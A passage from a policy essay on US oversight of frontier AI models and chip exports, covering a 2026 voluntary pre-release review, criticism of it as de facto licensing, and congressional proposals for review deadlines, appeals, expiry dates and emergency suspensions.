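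Members of Congress have stakes too. Brian Mast, the committee chairman who published the licence figures, sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would restrict chip sales to China. In his press release, he stresses sales to alleged military companies and says Nvidia proposed to rely on possible smuggling fronts. He also published the underlying documents, so readers can check his description.

People deserve more trust when they admit something that hurts their own case, as Sacks did when he said that China was rejecting the H200. A speaker's interests matter most when nobody else can check the claim. Other researchers could repeat Anthropic's test of whether rival models find the same software flaws as Fable, but they cannot examine whatever evidence intelligence officials had about Chinese access to Mythos.

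## What procedures would keep the line honest?

Officials with no hidden motive can still draw the line in the wrong place. They may have to decide within days, partly from secret intelligence, about a model that open-weight developers could match in six months. They also find out about only some of their mistakes. If they allow a dangerous model and someone uses it to shut down a hospital, investigators may trace the attack to that decision. If they block a safe model and a hospital's engineers miss a flaw it would have found, probably nobody will connect the missed flaw to the decision.

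Suppose wrongly releasing a model and wrongly blocking one do equal harm, but 90% of wrong releases are discovered and only 10% of wrong refusals. An official who saw all the harm would block a model if the chance that it was dangerous exceeded 50%, but one who judged by the visible mistakes would block it if that chance exceeded 10%. With chip exports, the bias can favor approval, because Nvidia can count the sales it loses to a refusal, while nobody can tell which exported chip helped to build a weapon.

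### The voluntary review

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" and gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

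Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two models. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not want such a process to "become the long-term default". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limit "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. By July 8 officials had approved a broad launch.

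Officials finished the review framework by August 1, as the order required, but have kept it secret. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only selected companies would know the details. Semafor pointed out in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that any company left out of the briefing would struggle to decide whether to take part. After the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued, the government released 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in early November the White House declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it made in September. The White House does not appear to have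 published the framework since.

Six companies also signed a White House accord on September 29. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary safety commitments. They include internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding.

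### Is it licensing in fact?

Critics with very different politics say the government now in effect licenses AI models. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". The law firm HSF Kramer explains that a developer might feel unable to refuse a review because the government could respond with sudden export controls. Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the limit on GPT-5.6 showed Anthropic was not a special case.

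The administration maintains that the framework is voluntary and that it balances American leadership in AI against cybersecurity risks. Companies may take part for their own reasons, and Just Security notes that industries often accept voluntary rules out of self-interest. The best evidence that the framework is voluntary would be a developer that declined a review, released a powerful model on schedule and suffered no reprisal. Until that happens, the critics have the stronger case, because the government has recently shown that it can take a model away within hours.

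The order's disclaimer also protects developers less than it seems to. A formal licensing law would normally give applicants published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. Developers now face much of the same pressure without those protections. The secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a government that lets one political party, but not the other, use a new model before an election.

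Some of the work done under the order would also be useful under a better law. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that any mandatory system would need a government test for when a model has become dangerous, and that the order creates one.

### What each procedure prevents

| Procedure | Mistake it guards against | Possible example |
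|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Treating similar models differently | Commerce restricted Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5 |
| Notice and comment | Wording that covers harmless work | The 2013 control on intrusion software |
| Predictions recorded in advance | Counting any outcome as success | Advocates cite smuggling as proof that chip controls work |
| Expiry dates | Keeping a control out of habit | The supercomputer limits of the 1990s |
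| Reviews of foreign availability | Restricting what anyone can download | Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5 |
| Independent technical assessment | Relying on one company's word | Amazon's report on Fable 5 |
| Appeal | Leaving a factual error in place | The Pentagon's listing of Xiaomi, which a judge blocked |
| Narrower remedies first | Shutting out people who pose no threat | Vetted users lost Mythos 5 |

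Officials can consult the public in advance on the general standard, including what evidence justifies a restriction and which remedies are available. They can then apply it quickly to a particular model when a jailbreak leaves no time for a two-month consultation.

Reviews of foreign availability have to keep pace with the technology. If a foreign equivalent is equally likely to appear at any time between two reviews, the control it makes useless will stay in place for half the interval on average. That is six months with yearly reviews and about six weeks with quarterly ones. A yearly review may be enough for chipmaking equipment, but a six-month delay is nearly as long as the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking skill.

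An appeal is possible even when some of the evidence is secret. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a US Navy site. A federal appeals court ruled two years later that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and reply to it. A similar rule for AI models would let a developer challenge a technical claim without learning how an intelligence agency heard about an attack.

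### Three plans for Congress

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a new agency with a legal duty to review advanced models for up to 30 days before release. It would check claims of an urgent threat within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to publish a written decision within 30 days. Orders would lapse if officials missed their deadlines, and companies could go to court.

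The remedies would depend on the danger. The agency would require a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak. If a model gave attackers moderate help, the agency might restrict access and require more logging. It would reserve emergency orders for acute threats. Rasser's timetable would not necessarily have shortened the June suspension, since a temporary order could last longer than 18 days. The improvement would have come from milder remedies and written reasons.

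In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado advises Congress on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF. She wants officials to give a developer written notice, a deadline for fixing the flaw and a right of appeal, and to escalate only if the repair fails. She also proposes a common scale for rating jailbreaks, like the one security experts use for software flaws, so that "severe risk" means the same thing to everyone.

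Before restricting a closed American model, officials would have to show that open-weight or foreign systems do not already offer the same ability. In Fable's case, Kimi K2.7 would have counted as such a system. GPT-5.5 would not have, which is sensible because the government could have restricted it as well. Maldonado also recommends writing the June 2 executive order into law, which is less convincing because it would make the secret threshold permanent unless Congress changed the order's terms.

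Dario Amodei (2026) published the most ambitious plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on November 30. It outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside AI companies, and would slow both the use of AI to build better AI and the pace of progress in general. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the government could block both releases and internal training, subject to "a well-defined administrative process". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls this close to "a license to train". Because the government would have so much power, the details of the administrative process matter more here than in the other two plans.

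Anthropic had drafted a more specific bill in October. Under it, the Commerce Department would ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, welcomes a test that a court can enforce, but warns that much depends on the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent". On the public evidence, Fable's reported jailbreak would probably have fallen well short of that threshold.

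Congress has passed none of these plans. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised comprehensive legislation, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected President Trump to veto it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

### A control written as a testable claim

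Suppose officials want to limit a new model with Mythos's hacking skills to vetted users. They could publish the restriction in this form:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To give defenders time to repair software before attackers have equally good tools |
| Start and end | January 4 to July 4, 2027 |
| Availability measure | Complete attacks in 40 attempts by each leading open-weight model on the 32-step simulated network |
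| Prediction | A 70% chance that no open-weight model will complete 20 or more before July 4 |
| Benefit measure | At least half of the serious flaws known on January 4 will have patches by July 4 |
| Condition for repeal | The control ends 14 days after an open-weight model completes 20 attacks |
| Extension | Only with new published findings and a new end date |

The six-month term reflects the gap between closed and open-weight models. The threshold of success in half the attempts falls between the result for Kimi K3, which succeeded in one of ten, and those for the strongest closed models, which succeeded in six or seven.

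A test with 40 attempts is much more reliable than one with ten. A model with a true success rate of 30% has a 15% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten attempts, but less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least 20 times in 40. A model with a true success rate of 60% passes the 40-attempt test about 93% of the time.

The two measures call for different responses. If an open-weight model reaches the threshold in March, the control should end. If none does but developers have patched only 10% of the flaws by July, defenders have failed to use the time the control gave them. Lifting it would then expose the remaining flaws, but extending it without other changes would probably waste another six months. Officials could extend it only if they also admitted more defenders or paid for more repairs.

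Neither measure counts the attacks that the control prevented, because nobody can observe those. But the predictions would gradually show how good the agency's judgement is. If it made ten independent predictions with 70% confidence and only three came true, a result that bad would have had about a 1% chance of happening if the agency's estimates were accurate.

A chip control would need a longer term and a rougher measure. Officials might predict that Huawei's yearly output of computing power will stay below 10% of Nvidia's through 2028, and agree to reconsider the control if it does not. Estimates of output are uncertain, so officials should specify in advance who will make them and by what method.

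### Secrecy and delay

The government has to publish chip rules because sellers cannot obey rules they have not seen, even though publishing a threshold helps people evade it, as Nvidia's H20 showed. But officials have good reason to keep the test questions for models secret, since developers could train on them and attackers might learn from them. An adversary gains much less from knowing how long a review lasts, who decides and how to appeal, so the government could publish most of its framework and keep the test classified. It could also give secret predictions to congressional auditors, who would check them later.

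A 30-day review lasts about a seventh as long as the average American lead over Chinese models. A developer would lose less of its lead than that, because it could keep training its next model during the review. Rasser adds that the review would largely overlap with testing companies already do. In the 72-hour check, the agency would test one specific claim about a model it had already examined.

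This depends on having enough staff. CAISI, which Rasser would build the agency on, has about 30 people and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. If the five developers with CAISI testing agreements each submitted ten models a year, it would have about four reviews under way at any time, with seven or eight people on each and nobody left for other work. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost $84 million a year.

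### Capture

An agency can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it regulates. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Rasser replies that the present system is already captured, since Amazon's chief executive could set off a shutdown with a private report to a cabinet secretary.

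Rasser's reply is persuasive about June, but he goes too far when he says a permanent agency must carry less risk. Large companies could lobby it for decades and offer its staff jobs. Rasser proposes fixed terms for its leaders, rules on conflicts of interest, several competing evaluators, and public funding instead of industry fees. Under the framework Amodei published in June, developers would hire their own evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason to please them. An agency that assigned evaluators and paid them from public money would remove much of that incentive.

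### Expiry dates and stockpiling

An expiry date can help an adversary plan. If a control on chipmaking machines lapsed for a month, Chinese buyers could order as many machines as possible and use them for years. Manufacturers could build up stock before the lapse. Access to a hosted model is much harder to stockpile, although a developer could use a lapse to collect the model's answers for distillation.

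Controls should therefore expire in different ways. A restriction on a hosted model can end automatically, because the government can impose a new one if the danger returns. A restriction on long-lived equipment should stay in force for a short, fixed period while officials decide whether to renew it. If they let it end, they could cap sales in the first year afterward. They would still have to justify renewing it, so it could not continue just because everyone had forgotten about it.

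### Discretion in an emergency

No list of criteria can anticipate every threat, and an attack can spread over a weekend. Rasser's timetable is too slow for such an attack because the temporary order comes only after the 72-hour review. Someone has to be able to act on the first evening, possibly on intelligence they cannot show the developer.

Suppose a shutdown costs users $10 million a day and would stop an attack costing $1 billion. The shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 1% a day. On the first evening, officials may not know whether the chance is 0.1% or 10%, but a few days of testing should narrow that range.

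A law could let one named official suspend a model immediately for up to 72 hours during the review. The developer would get a written reason the same day that left out secret sources, and the suspension would end automatically unless the reviewers confirmed the danger. The six months that the 1991 export control panel allowed for emergency controls would be too long, because a model can lose most of its lead over open-weight rivals in that time. Congress would also have to forbid a second suspension based on the same evidence, or officials could renew a three-day order indefinitely.
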